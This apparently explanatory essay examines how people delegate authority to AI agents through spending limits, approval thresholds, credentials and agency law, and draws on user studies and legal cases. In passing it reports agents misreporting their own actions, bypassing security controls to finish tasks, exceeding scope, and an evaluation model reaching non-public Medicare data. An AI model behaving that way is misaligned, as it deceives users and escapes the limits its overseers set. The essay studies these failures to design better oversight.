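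A *deposit* gives an agent's owner something to lose. Suppose the Baixa hotel gains 50 euros each time it switches a guest to a worse room, and there is a 10% chance that anyone proves it. If the hotel loses its deposit when the switch is proved, a deposit of more than 500 euros will deter an owner who cares only about money. The deposit has to grow with the number of victims. If the hotel can cheat 20 guests before the first complaint succeeds, it gains 1,000 euros, and a 500-euro deposit no longer deters it. Somebody also has to decide whether the room was worse. Deposits have less effect on honest mistakes, because an agent that confuses two dates will do so whatever its owner stands to lose, but the money can compensate the guest.

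*Reputation* is the only one of the four that directly concerns how an agent has behaved with other customers. It is good evidence if the reports are honest, the earlier bookings were like this one, and the agent hasn't changed since.

The four kinds of evidence work better together. Reputation depends on identities that are hard to replace, and deposits depend on proof of what happened. In 2025, developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain intended to combine these kinds of evidence. It sets up public registers of agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks on agents' work, and the checkers can risk deposits of their own. According to the proposal, fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation, and registration can't guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises.

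There is little public sign that companies use Marsh's formulas, or Castelfranchi and Falcone's, in agents available today. None of the five protocols that Bansal and colleagues list includes a way to work out whether a stranger deserves trust, so agents have to do that themselves. The idea behind the beta formula's imaginary reports is more widely used. When Jøsang and Ismail described the formula, eBay just added ratings together, but many websites now adjust their averages so that something with two excellent reviews doesn't outrank something with 2,000 very good ones.

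The older models may have become less popular partly because language models can use evidence that nobody has turned into numbers, such as a long complaint about a tram line. But the marketplace experiment suggests a reason to keep some of the decision in a separate program that doesn't read sellers' messages. The employee's agent could use its language model to find suitable rooms and question the hotels, while a few lines of ordinary code look up each hotel's record and limit how much the agent may pay in advance. A hotel with no record would score 0.5 whatever its agent had written, and the code could allow the booking only if the employee pays on arrival.

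## How much authority to hand over

A rule that the employee pays on arrival limits what her agent can do with her money, whatever the agent concludes about the hotel. She can limit the agent in many other ways. Authority is what a principal permits an agent to do, and it ranges from "show me some flights" to "run my calendar for a year". Trust is the principal's willingness to depend on the agent's choices. Authority and trust usually rise together, but either can rise without the other.

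Suppose the employee thinks her agent picks better hotels than she does, but her company requires a manager to approve every booking. She trusts the agent but can't give it permission to pay. A programmer, by contrast, might let an agent she has never used rewrite anything in a spare copy of her project, because she can test the result and delete the copy if it fails. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this kind of arrangement "trustless" delegation and think it suits tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs.

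### What a principal decides

A principal who grants authority has to decide which actions the agent may take, how much it may spend, how long the permission lasts and which steps need her approval. For the Lisbon trip, the employee might settle on this:

| Action | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Messages from this client | Not needed |
| Book travel she can cancel free of charge | 400 euros in total | Not needed, but the agent tells her |
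| Book travel she can't cancel | The same 400 euros | Needed each time |
| Write to the client | Drafts only | She sends the message herself |

All of these permissions would end on the day she flies home.

If the limit is 400 euros per purchase instead of 400 in total, an agent that books the wrong hotel three times can spend 1,200. If the permission has no end date, the agent can still read the client's messages next spring, when she has forgotten about the permission and the company may have replaced the model. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as whether an agent's authority matches its task, and whether anyone can see an important change before it takes effect. Its examples are fairly routine, such as an agent that reads log files and then changes a computing job's settings.

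Few people will fill in a table like this before every trip. *Assistant or Actor?* warns that if a permission system has too many options, users may allow nearly everything or forbid nearly everything. The company's default settings will therefore determine much of what its agent is allowed to do.

### Two thresholds

Users of Pattie Maes's learning agents controlled how much authority to hand over by setting two confidence thresholds. Maes and Kozierok had each agent calculate its confidence, between 0 and 1, that it had found the right action. Below the "tell-me" threshold, the agent did nothing. Between that and the higher "do-it" threshold, it suggested the action and waited. Above the "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking.

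Users could set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. Suppose a woman sets "tell-me" at 0.3 for everything, and "do-it" at 0.8 for filing a message and 0.95 for deleting one. If her mail agent is 0.85 confident that a newsletter should be filed, it files it without asking, but if it is equally confident that the newsletter should be deleted, it only suggests deleting it. At 0.2 confidence, it neither acts nor makes a suggestion in either case.

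She can calculate where the upper threshold should be. Suppose she takes 0.1 minutes to answer a suggestion and one minute to find a wrongly filed message. If the agent is right with probability *c*, letting it act takes an average of (1 − *c*) × 1 minutes of her time, which is less than 0.1 when *c* is above 0.9. If recovering from a wrong deletion takes ten minutes, *c* has to be above 0.99. In general, if answering a suggestion takes time *a* and recovering from a wrong action takes time *L*, the agent should act alone when its chance of being right is above 1 − *a*/*L*.

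A confidence threshold works only if the agent's confidence matches its actual chance of being right. Maes and Kozierok's agents based their confidence on what the user had done with similar messages, so an agent with a score of 0.9 might be right 99% of the time or 70%. The agent kept a list of everything it had done by itself, so a patient user could count the mistakes and adjust the threshold.

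The design also let an agent's authority grow without anyone changing a setting. A new agent had seen few examples, so its confidence was low and it mostly did nothing or made suggestions. Maes and Kozierok thought it would probably be a mistake to give people a sophisticated, autonomous agent from the start. They agreed with Shneiderman that such an agent would leave its user feeling that she had lost control. Agents built on language models, however, can usually do a great deal on the first day, before the user has any idea how they make decisions, so somebody has to deliberately limit their authority.

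An agent's confidence also can't replace permission. The employee's agent might be 99% sure that she would want to move Tuesday's staff meeting to catch a cheaper flight, and it might be right, but her colleagues would still expect her to make that decision.

### Before, during and after the task

Milewski and Lewis divided a user's controls over an agent into those used before, during and after the task. For the Lisbon trip, the user can set a spending limit beforehand, watch or stop the agent while it works, and review the bookings afterwards. Maes's mail agent had all three kinds of control, in its thresholds, suggestions and list of completed actions.

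Controls set before a task take none of users' time while it runs, but users have to foresee what could go wrong. Controls during the task let users deal with surprises, but only if they are paying attention, which takes up the time they hoped to save. Checking afterwards is convenient, but useless for anything they can't undo. It therefore makes sense to do most of the checking of reversible steps at the end and settle irreversible ones earlier.

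*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations for the same three stages. Before the task, an agent could give a "dry run", a preview of the whole job that lets the user correct misunderstandings. While the agent works, the screen could group its actions under the user's goals and show where the plan has changed, since a long chronological log is tedious to read. Afterwards, the system could supply screenshots or a short replay, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. In about 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from online forums, the agent had misreported its own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file that it hadn't touched.

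### Levels of autonomy

Another approach is to assign a level to an agent's overall freedom. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels, named after the user's role. As an *operator*, the employee directs the trip and the agent helps when she asks. As a *collaborator*, she shares the planning and the work with it. As a *consultant*, she lets the agent lead but answers its questions about her preferences. As an *approver*, she hears from it only when it reaches a risky step or gets stuck. As an *observer*, she can watch it and switch it off.

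Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can therefore have a very capable agent work under a user who acts as its operator. This usefully corrects the common assumption that a better model should automatically get more freedom.

A single level can still hide differences between an agent's tasks. In the employee's table, she is an observer when the agent reads email, an approver when it buys a non-refundable ticket, and close to an operator when it writes to the client. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that designers of automation in general should choose a level for each function. A machine might, for example, gather information entirely by itself and leave the decision to a person.

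*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) goes further and treats the degree of delegation as a number that software learns and adjusts to the circumstances while the agents are working. In principle, such a system could give an agent more freedom when booking a routine return flight than a trip with three connections. But a user would find it much harder to predict what a learned number will allow her agent to do than to remember a rule such as "never email my clients" and tell when the agent has broken it.

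### Matching authority to the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks, transfer authority and responsibility, set clear roles and limits, and establish trust between the parties. Their proposed framework draws heavily on research about human organisations. It covers people who delegate to agents, agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that delegate to people.

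They list 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, including its complexity, its cost and how much private information it needs. *Verifiability* (how easily someone can check the result) and *reversibility* (how fully someone can undo the effects) seem to matter most in deciding how much authority to hand over.

A hotel booking with free cancellation is easy to check and easy to undo, so the agent can go ahead. A non-refundable ticket is just as easy to check, but checking it helps only before payment. A summary of the client's last forty emails is slow to check, though a bad one does little harm while it stays in a draft. The employee has good reason to keep the task of negotiating a fee with the client by email, because she can't easily tell whether different wording would have got a better price, and she can't take back an offer the client has read.

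Kay expected agents to spread fastest where mistakes are easy to undo. How easy they are to undo depends partly on design. A mail program can hold a message for ten minutes so that the user can still cancel it, and an airline can allow free cancellation of a ticket for a day. The employee can then let the agent act at once and check the result later. This often suits her better than being interrupted in a meeting to approve the action, as long as she checks before the time runs out.

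Tomašev and colleagues say that irreversible tasks need a steeper "authority gradient", but this conflicts with another part of their framework. The term comes from aviation, where it describes a gap in rank or experience wide enough to hinder communication. They explain that a junior person facing a steep gradient may not voice a concern, and an agent inclined to please may likewise fail to question a bad request. But the employee would especially want her agent to object before making an irreversible payment for a flight that lands after the meeting. An agent can have tight limits on what it may do and still be free to object, but the term "authority gradient" blurs this distinction.

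### When an agent delegates to another agent

The travel agent might pass the hotel search to a second agent that specialises in Lisbon. The hotel then receives a booking from an agent the employee has never heard of, and the hotel needs to know whether she authorised the purchase. Authenticated delegation is an attempt to let the agent prove that she did.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. The owner issues a digital credential that names one agent and lists what it may do and when. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can cancel it early if the agent misbehaves. South, Marro and colleagues made a related proposal in 2025 to extend the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

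Because the credential names only the travel agent, the Lisbon specialist can't use it and needs one of its own. The new credential should allow no more than the first and expire no later. If the travel agent gives a flight agent and a hotel agent each a copy of its 400-euro limit, together they can spend 800 euros, although the employee authorised only 400. The travel agent has to divide the money between them, perhaps 250 and 150. If the employee cancels the travel agent's permission, any permissions the agent passed on should end too.

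Credentials can pass permissions down the chain without passing on the reasons for them. Suppose the employee asks for a quiet room near the client's office. The travel agent asks the specialist for "a room within a kilometre, under 150 euros", and the specialist books the cheapest one, which is non-refundable and above a bar. The booking is within the permissions, but she gets a noisy room because the travel agent left out her request for quiet. If each of three handovers independently had a 95% chance of preserving what she wanted, all three would preserve it only about 86% of the time.

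Tomašev and colleagues explain this with a term from management research, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI models comply with nearly anything that doesn't break a definite rule, so their zone is wide, and each agent in a long chain may pass a misunderstanding along. They want agents that can recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then question it or ask a person. This would help with the room above the bar only if the specialist knew there was something to ask about, and the travel agent had already left out the word "quiet".

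### What people want, and what they regret

The study *Assistant or Actor?* shows how people react when an agent uses authority they have given it. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent searched a folder for a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned two days of work and identified which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated it on several five-point scales.

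Average trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10, compared with between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. The wish that the agent would ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. The researchers call it "delegation regret" when a person accepts that the agent did a job well but regrets that it acted without her approval.

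The students had told the agent to send the email. One of them acknowledged this but still thought there should be a safeguard, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. So someone who tells an agent to "write and send" an email may still want to check the draft first. A human assistant given the same instruction might well show her employer the draft, at least the first few times.

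The researchers think the email drew this reaction because it was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone weren't enough. They compare it with the assignment task, which had higher stakes but caused little concern. However, their table of tasks labels the assignment irreversible too. That label seems to describe a submission the agent never made, since the agent only identified the file and the student could check it before handing it in. The email also got the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. In addition, the students all did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first. The researchers accept that the study can't separate irreversibility from these other differences. It does suggest that people using the same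 agent on the same afternoon want very different amounts of control for different tasks.

Mittal and colleagues looked at a much wider range of complaints. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find and categorize the failures described in them. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted the failures into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Agents that went beyond the task made up 7.5%, and those that took a serious step without asking made up 4.2%. Agents that asked too often made up only 1.2%.

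These percentages are a poor measure of how often each failure happens. When the researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, how often those users had met each category had almost no correlation with how often it appeared in the forums (ρ = 0.03). People post about failures that anger them, and only if they notice them. In 42 reports, the agent had handed work to other agents in a way the user hadn't approved, for example by giving them too many permissions. These made up only 0.6% of the total, possibly because few users would ever see this happen.

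The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious a failure seemed, the harder they expected it to be to notice (ρ = −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of five for seriousness, while asking too often scored 1.93. On these ratings, an agent that isn't sure whether to ask should ask. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. They also judged one failure at a time, whereas the harm from too many requests builds up over weeks.

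*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults. Each considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People were divided on personal finance, which ranked third among the nine areas for handing over the entire task and second for handing over none of it.

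People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI more, by about half a point for each extra point of trust after allowing for the other factors. How much collaboration they thought a task needed made almost no difference to how much they wanted to delegate. Somebody can therefore want an agent to do most of the work while staying closely involved themselves, which is hard to express on a single scale from manual to automatic. Wheeler and colleagues suggest asking separately how much the AI does, how involved the person stays, who leads and who has the final say.

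They also conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision. Some answers fit this well. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a final say. Far more included a request for help with the task (66.2%) or for the AI to carry it out (48.0%). A quarter included both, but asking for both isn't the same as asking to keep the final decision. The 8.8% may understate how many people want the final decision, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people might take the right to say no for granted.

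Communication ranked second in the survey for willingness to delegate, although sending an email caused the most concern among the students using OpenClaw. The results aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered several kinds of communication task. But the survey respondents were imagining an agent that works, while the students had just seen a message go out in their name. Many people may not know which actions they want to approve until an agent has acted without asking them.

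### When an agent exceeds its scope

Suppose the employee asks her agent to get her into a gym class that has a waiting list. It could check for cancellations every few minutes, which she would probably welcome. But if it moved her ahead of people who had been waiting longer, it would achieve her goal by doing something she had no right to authorise. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, because moving up the list costs nothing. She wouldn't notice it by checking the result either, because she would see only a confirmed place in the class.

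A more capable agent may find more of these routes. Five of the 17 users Mittal and colleagues asked said they had experienced an agent bypassing a safety or security control to continue a task.

A limit is more reliable when another program enforces it than when the agent is only told to follow it. If the employee writes "don't email the client" in her request, she depends on the agent to obey, whereas a mail connection that allows only drafts will block the message whatever the agent does. Yet changing the instructions was the most common remedy that experienced users described in Mittal and colleagues' study, at 36% of the total, even though ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the forum posts. Problems with following instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reported failures over 18 months, so instructions may be getting more dependable.

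Technical limits also have gaps. A gym's website has no setting that forbids pushing in ahead of others, because the people who wrote the settings didn't think of it. The agent has to understand this for itself or stop and ask.

### Whether approval keeps people in charge

When an agent asks for approval, the user decides at the point when she knows most about the action, and nothing irreversible happens until she agrees. Such requests would have prevented most of the regret among the OpenClaw users.

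*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, raises the opposite worry. A person can be out of the loop even while still clicking "allow". In Anthropic's test, for instance, the paid professionals refused a dangerous command less often after many requests than early in a session. One person may also have to supervise several agents. If each agent asks 12 questions an hour and each answer takes a minute of careful thought, answering five agents takes up all of her time.

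Approval requests save the employee less time when she checks them less carefully. Suppose 2% of the agent's bookings are wrong, she loses 200 minutes to each wrong one, and a request takes 30 seconds to answer. If she catches 80% of the errors that reach her, each request saves her 3.2 minutes on average, far more than the half minute she spends answering it. At 5%, it saves only 0.2 minutes, which is less than she spends. The break-even point is 12.5%. Below that, she would do better to drop the request and use some other protection, such as a refundable fare.

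People can stay in charge without approving every step. The OpenClaw users wanted to be asked about one task in five, and Anthropic's more experienced users let the agent run and interrupted it when something went wrong. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends that the agent ask for approval when it moves from preparation to action. It can search, compare and draft freely, then stop before it pays or sends anything. An employee who gets one request per trip instead of thirty is much more likely to read it.

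This reply seems right, but it leaves two problems. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need the user's approval, and an agent that decides this itself can get it wrong without the user ever finding out. Keeping requests rare also doesn't guarantee that users will pay attention to them. In Anthropic's test, more than four in five of the professionals approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

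A request that includes the relevant details should help with the second difficulty. "Allow payment?" gives the employee nothing to check, but "Pay 290 euros, non-refundable, landing at 11:40 for a meeting at 12:00" lets her see the problem in a few seconds. She could answer that request sensibly on a busy morning, if the agent or the screen's designer had put the two times side by side.

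## Whose interests the agent serves and who answers for it

Spending limits and approval requests give the employee some control over her agent, but the company that runs it decides how it ranks the flights. The company chose the model, wrote the standing instructions that the model receives before hers, and can change both without telling her. It also has its own reasons to prefer some results to others, since it may earn commissions, want data about her trips, or save money by having the agent search fewer sites.

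The company that deploys an agent is often a third party, separate from the agent and the seller, and it can steer the agent to benefit itself at the user's expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls this the "agentic loyalty problem". According to MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026), a study by the advertising agency Horizon Media found shoppers sceptical that AI agents act in their best interest.

### The principal-agent problem

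Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in one's interest. Suppose the employee hires a man to book her travel. Before she hires him, he knows more than she does about how good he is at it (hidden information). Once he starts, she can't see how hard he searches or why he picks a particular flight (hidden action). He also wants to earn more and work less, while she wants a cheap flight at a good hour (diverging interests). If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would tell her about his weaknesses and she wouldn't need to watch him. If she could see everything he did, she could refuse to pay for bad work.

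She could give him a reason to want what she wants, but this can cost more than it saves. Suppose she has 400 euros to spend and promises him a tenth of whatever he saves. He earns 16 euros if he books the direct flight at 240 euros, and 11 if he books the one through Madrid at 290. If the airline that flies through Madrid also pays him a secret commission of 20 euros, he makes 31 euros by choosing the worse flight. She would have to give him more than 40% of the savings to outbid the commission. The direct flight would then cost her over 304 euros including his share, while the flight through Madrid costs her 301 under the original deal. Economists call what a principal loses through an agent's conduct, plus what she spends on preventing it, "agency costs".

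The usual remedies affect a program and the company behind it very differently:

| Remedy | Human travel agent | Program | Company that runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to results | Gives him a reason to find the better flight | No effect by itself | Works if it outweighs the commissions |
| Dismissal | Costs him his income | Stops further mistakes but deters nothing | Costs it one customer among many |
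| Reputation | Affects his next job | No effect by itself | Works if customers can see the fault |
| Fines and damages | Take his money | It has no money to take | Work if somebody can prove the loss |

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) explains why the program's column is so weak. Rewards and penalties work on people because people want money, freedom and a good name, and software doesn't want these by default. Engineers building in such wants could make matters worse. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to take the commission, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Agents also often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation, and incentives can't fix that.

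However, developers train many models by rewarding some outputs over others, which works rather like a bonus scheme and can fail in the same way. Kolt points out that agents are likely to reach goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those that are hard to measure. So incentives have some influence on software, but the developer sets them during training and the employee can't.

### What the law requires of human agents

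Long before economists studied the problem, courts had to deal with agents who cheated their principals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the American rules published in 2006, sets out what an agent owes the person for whom he acts. Four of the duties matter most here:

- **Loyalty.** He must act for her benefit in everything connected with the task. He may not profit from the deal behind her back, act for the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for his own purposes.
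- **Obedience.** He must stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions.
- **Care.** He must show the competence and diligence that such agents normally show, and more if he has special skills.
- **Disclosure.** He must make a reasonable effort to tell her facts that she would want to know or that bear on his duties.

If the employee had hired a human agent who did what the program did in the commission case, he would have breached the duty of loyalty by taking the money and the duty of disclosure by hiding it, even if he had followed her instructions exactly. A court could normally make him hand over the commission whether or not she could show a loss.

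The duty of loyalty also lets the principal keep her instructions short, because she doesn't have to forbid every way the agent might exploit a gap in them. For example, "book me a flight" already excludes choosing the airline that pays him. The *Restatement* adds that the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes ask her.

The rules also cover agents who pass work on. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He is responsible to her for what the subagent does. If the same rule applied to software, a travel agent that hired a Lisbon hotel specialist without the employee's consent would be responsible to her for a bad booking, and she would not have to pursue the specialist's owner.

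### Whether software could owe the same duties

The *Restatement* currently treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program can be neither an agent nor a principal in law. Kolt accepts this and uses the duties as a guide to what designers and lawmakers should aim for.

Kolt reviews several proposals for making agents loyal to their users. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues want AI systems to put their users' interests above those of other parties. Other proposals would require an agent to disclose possible conflicts of interest and forbid it from sharing information against the user's interests. Kolt also adapts an idea from two privacy scholars, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, under which the law would presume disloyalty until someone explained how the agent's action served the user.

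The presumption would help the employee a great deal. Currently, she has to discover that a 240-euro flight existed before she can complain about the one at 290. Under the presumption, the company would have to explain why its agent chose the more expensive flight, and the commission would not count as an explanation. Nobody will write or read a justification for every booking, so an auditor could instead demand explanations for a random sample.

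A program has no assets and no legal personality, so a user who won a case against it would collect nothing. That is a good reason to place such duties on a company, but several companies may be involved. One may have developed the model, another built the travel agent on top of it, and a third supplied the fares. If the law assigned liability to whoever controlled the agent most closely, each company would have a reason to control it less. Kolt prefers to base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. By that test, most of the liability for a hidden bias should fall on the company that runs the agent, which can compare the fares the agent chose with those it rejected.

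*Liability for Distributed AI*, a 1996 paper by the lawyer Curtis Karnow, proposed a "Turing Registry" that would compensate people harmed by the unpredictable acts of AI without deciding which program was responsible. The registry would suit a failure that arose among six agents from six companies, but it suits the commission case badly, because a company that profits from steering its customers ought to pay for the harm itself.

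A duty of disclosure raises another problem, because researchers have no settled way to establish what a model "knows". Here too it helps to look at the company rather than the model. The agent's records can show that it retrieved the 240-euro fare, even if nobody can establish whether the model "knew" about it.

The objection about opposed interests is harder to answer. Suppose the employee's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent and the same company runs both. She would pay up to 150 euros for the room, and the hotel would accept 90. Loyalty to her means pushing the price down, and loyalty to the hotel means pushing it up. If the company takes 10% of the price, it earns 9 euros at one end of the range and 15 at the other, so it isn't neutral either. Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt quotes, criticised a similar proposal to make online companies owe loyalty to their users: "A fiduciary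 with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction." (A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest.)

Human agents who act for both sides can ask both for consent, but Kolt doubts that a company with millions of users could do this meaningfully. The company could still promise to charge a flat fee and keep each side's limits secret from the other. Secrecy may be easier to maintain with software, since engineers can separate two copies of a program more thoroughly than a law firm can separate two partners who talk to each other. But the company would still decide how hard each copy bargains, and neither the employee nor the hotel could easily check what it had decided.

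Kolt thinks agents should serve a wider range of interests than those of their users alone. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, might make money for its owner through unfair pricing or environmentally harmful products. The concern is reasonable, but an agent that weighs its user's wishes against the good of society has far more discretion than one that books a flight within fixed rules. Human agents already have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, which protects other people without asking each agent to decide what society needs. Kolt leaves open how to measure and combine the interests he wants agents to serve.

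### What web browsers do for their users

Another approach is to agree on what an agent may do before anyone uses it. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that the web browser, which engineers call a "user agent", is software that already represents people. Without browsers, the employee might have to install a separate program from every airline, bank and government office she dealt with, each with full access to her computer. The browser instead gives every site the same limited set of abilities.

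Nottingham describes this as collective bargaining. A single user has almost no power over a large website, and when each user has to negotiate alone, the result is cookie banners that people click away. Browser makers, websites and others instead work out the terms in open standards bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium. Every user gets the same terms, and anyone who dislikes how one browser represents her can switch to another.

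AI agents have no such agreed role, so the employee can't know what she is getting, and the hotel can't know what the agent will do with its data. Nottingham expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts regulate them, and to have more trouble elsewhere. He also thinks running an agent in a sealed environment isn't enough, because if every agent can still ask for intrusive permissions, people will get tired of refusing.

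The comparison has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Google kept data about people who used the private mode of its own browser, Chrome, so open standards don't make every browser loyal. A browser's job is also much narrower than an agent's. Standards can specify whether a page may use the camera, but not which flight suits the employee. They could still require every travel agent program to label commissions the same way, keep a list of the fares it rejected, and use her mailbox only for the trip at hand. She would then have fewer settings to choose and could compare agents fairly.

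### The institutions behind human delegation

Dykstra (2026), a security researcher, argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that delegating work to people whose minds we can't inspect works because of institutions that took centuries to build. He is answering the objection that people have always delegated this way, so it may seem odd to worry about software for that reason. A colleague who approves a change can face questions, testify in court, or lose her licence or job, but a program's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for it to.

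Dykstra adds three other differences. Meetings and audits developed to handle the amount of work people produce, and agents can produce more than they can handle. An outsider who wants to manipulate a human colleague has to deceive her, and organisations train their staff to resist deception, but anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try prompt injection. People say "I don't know" or ask for help, while current systems tend to sound fluent whether or not they know the answer.

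He accepts that human delegation often goes wrong too, and the last difference is one of degree, since many people bluff. His comparison also leaves out the institutions that societies have built around machines. Nobody can question a lift, but an inspector checks it every year, its manufacturer has to repair known faults, and an insurer pays if it injures someone. Similar institutions could cover agents without anyone treating them as colleagues.

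The company behind an agent can be held partly accountable for what the agent does, because it has money, managers who can testify, and a reputation to protect. It can also make the agent harder to manipulate, which users can't do. But the company answers for a mistake only if somebody finds it, traces it to the company and thinks it worth pursuing. An employee who has lost 50 euros won't go to court. If 10,000 customers have each lost 50 euros, the company has cost them half a million euros in total, perhaps without any of them knowing.

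One advantage agents have over human delegates is that their makers can design them to record everything they do. Dykstra wants an organisation to be able to inspect the evidence for an agent's action, see what remains unknown and name the person responsible. The confirmation for the Lisbon booking could list the fares the agent compared, the sites it did not search and the office that handles complaints. The company would still hold the full records, so an outside inspector would need a right to see them.

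### Two cases

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website which said that the airline did not grant the reduction after the trip. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused.

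Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page was more accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

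The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. The chatbot gave information on its owner's behalf about the owner's fares. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and knew he had lost money. The employee's agent, by contrast, acts for her, buys from someone else, and may leave no sign that anything is wrong.

The other case involved no customer. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing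 a publicly available address. The company said the model had not accessed personal health records or other sensitive data.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that the week before, it had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He also supported mandatory incident reporting, because OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures.

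OpenAI, unlike Air Canada, did not blame the software, but being answerable involves more than accepting blame. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had offered an apology, an explanation and better monitoring, and the Australian government had set up a task force and was considering new rules. Air Canada had to pay although it denied responsibility, because its customer knew what had happened and had somewhere to take his claim. OpenAI accepted responsibility but decided for itself when to tell the Australian government what it had found. The Medicare case therefore supports Dykstra's argument more than the Air Canada case does. A company that can answer for its agent still needs an outside rule on when it must disclose what it finds.

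### Who pays for a bad purchase

If the employee's agent buys the wrong ticket, the airline will probably hold her to the purchase. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties agree otherwise. Countries that enact the model law can include an exception for actions the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. The exception might cover an agent that buys forty seats for one traveller, but it wouldn't cover one seat in the wrong week, because that would look to the airline like any other sale.

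These rules make sense for the airline, which can't tell a mistaken booking from a deliberate one. A seller may not even know that it is dealing with an agent, or whom the agent acts for. *AI Agents and the Law* treats this as a separate "disclosure problem", since the law of agency also protects the third parties that agents deal with. Amazon made a related complaint in 2025 when it sued Perplexity, accusing the company of hiding that its Comet browser was shopping for customers on Amazon's site.

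The employee can try to recover her loss from the company that runs her agent, but her rights will depend largely on a contract the company wrote. New laws help her only in part. Since January 2026, companies sued in California over harm from AI have not been able to defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. That removes the excuse that worried Ryan, but the employee still has to prove that the company did something wrong. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as an overpriced flight.

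In a 1995 interview, Pattie Maes predicted that people would "question who is responsible for the actions of an agent", though she was convinced that they would not be able to live without agents. When *Wired* asked her in January 2025 how her view had changed, she talked about design. According to MIT Media Lab, she criticised the engineers and said that agents are still easy to trick and that misplaced confidence leads users to accept answers they shouldn't.

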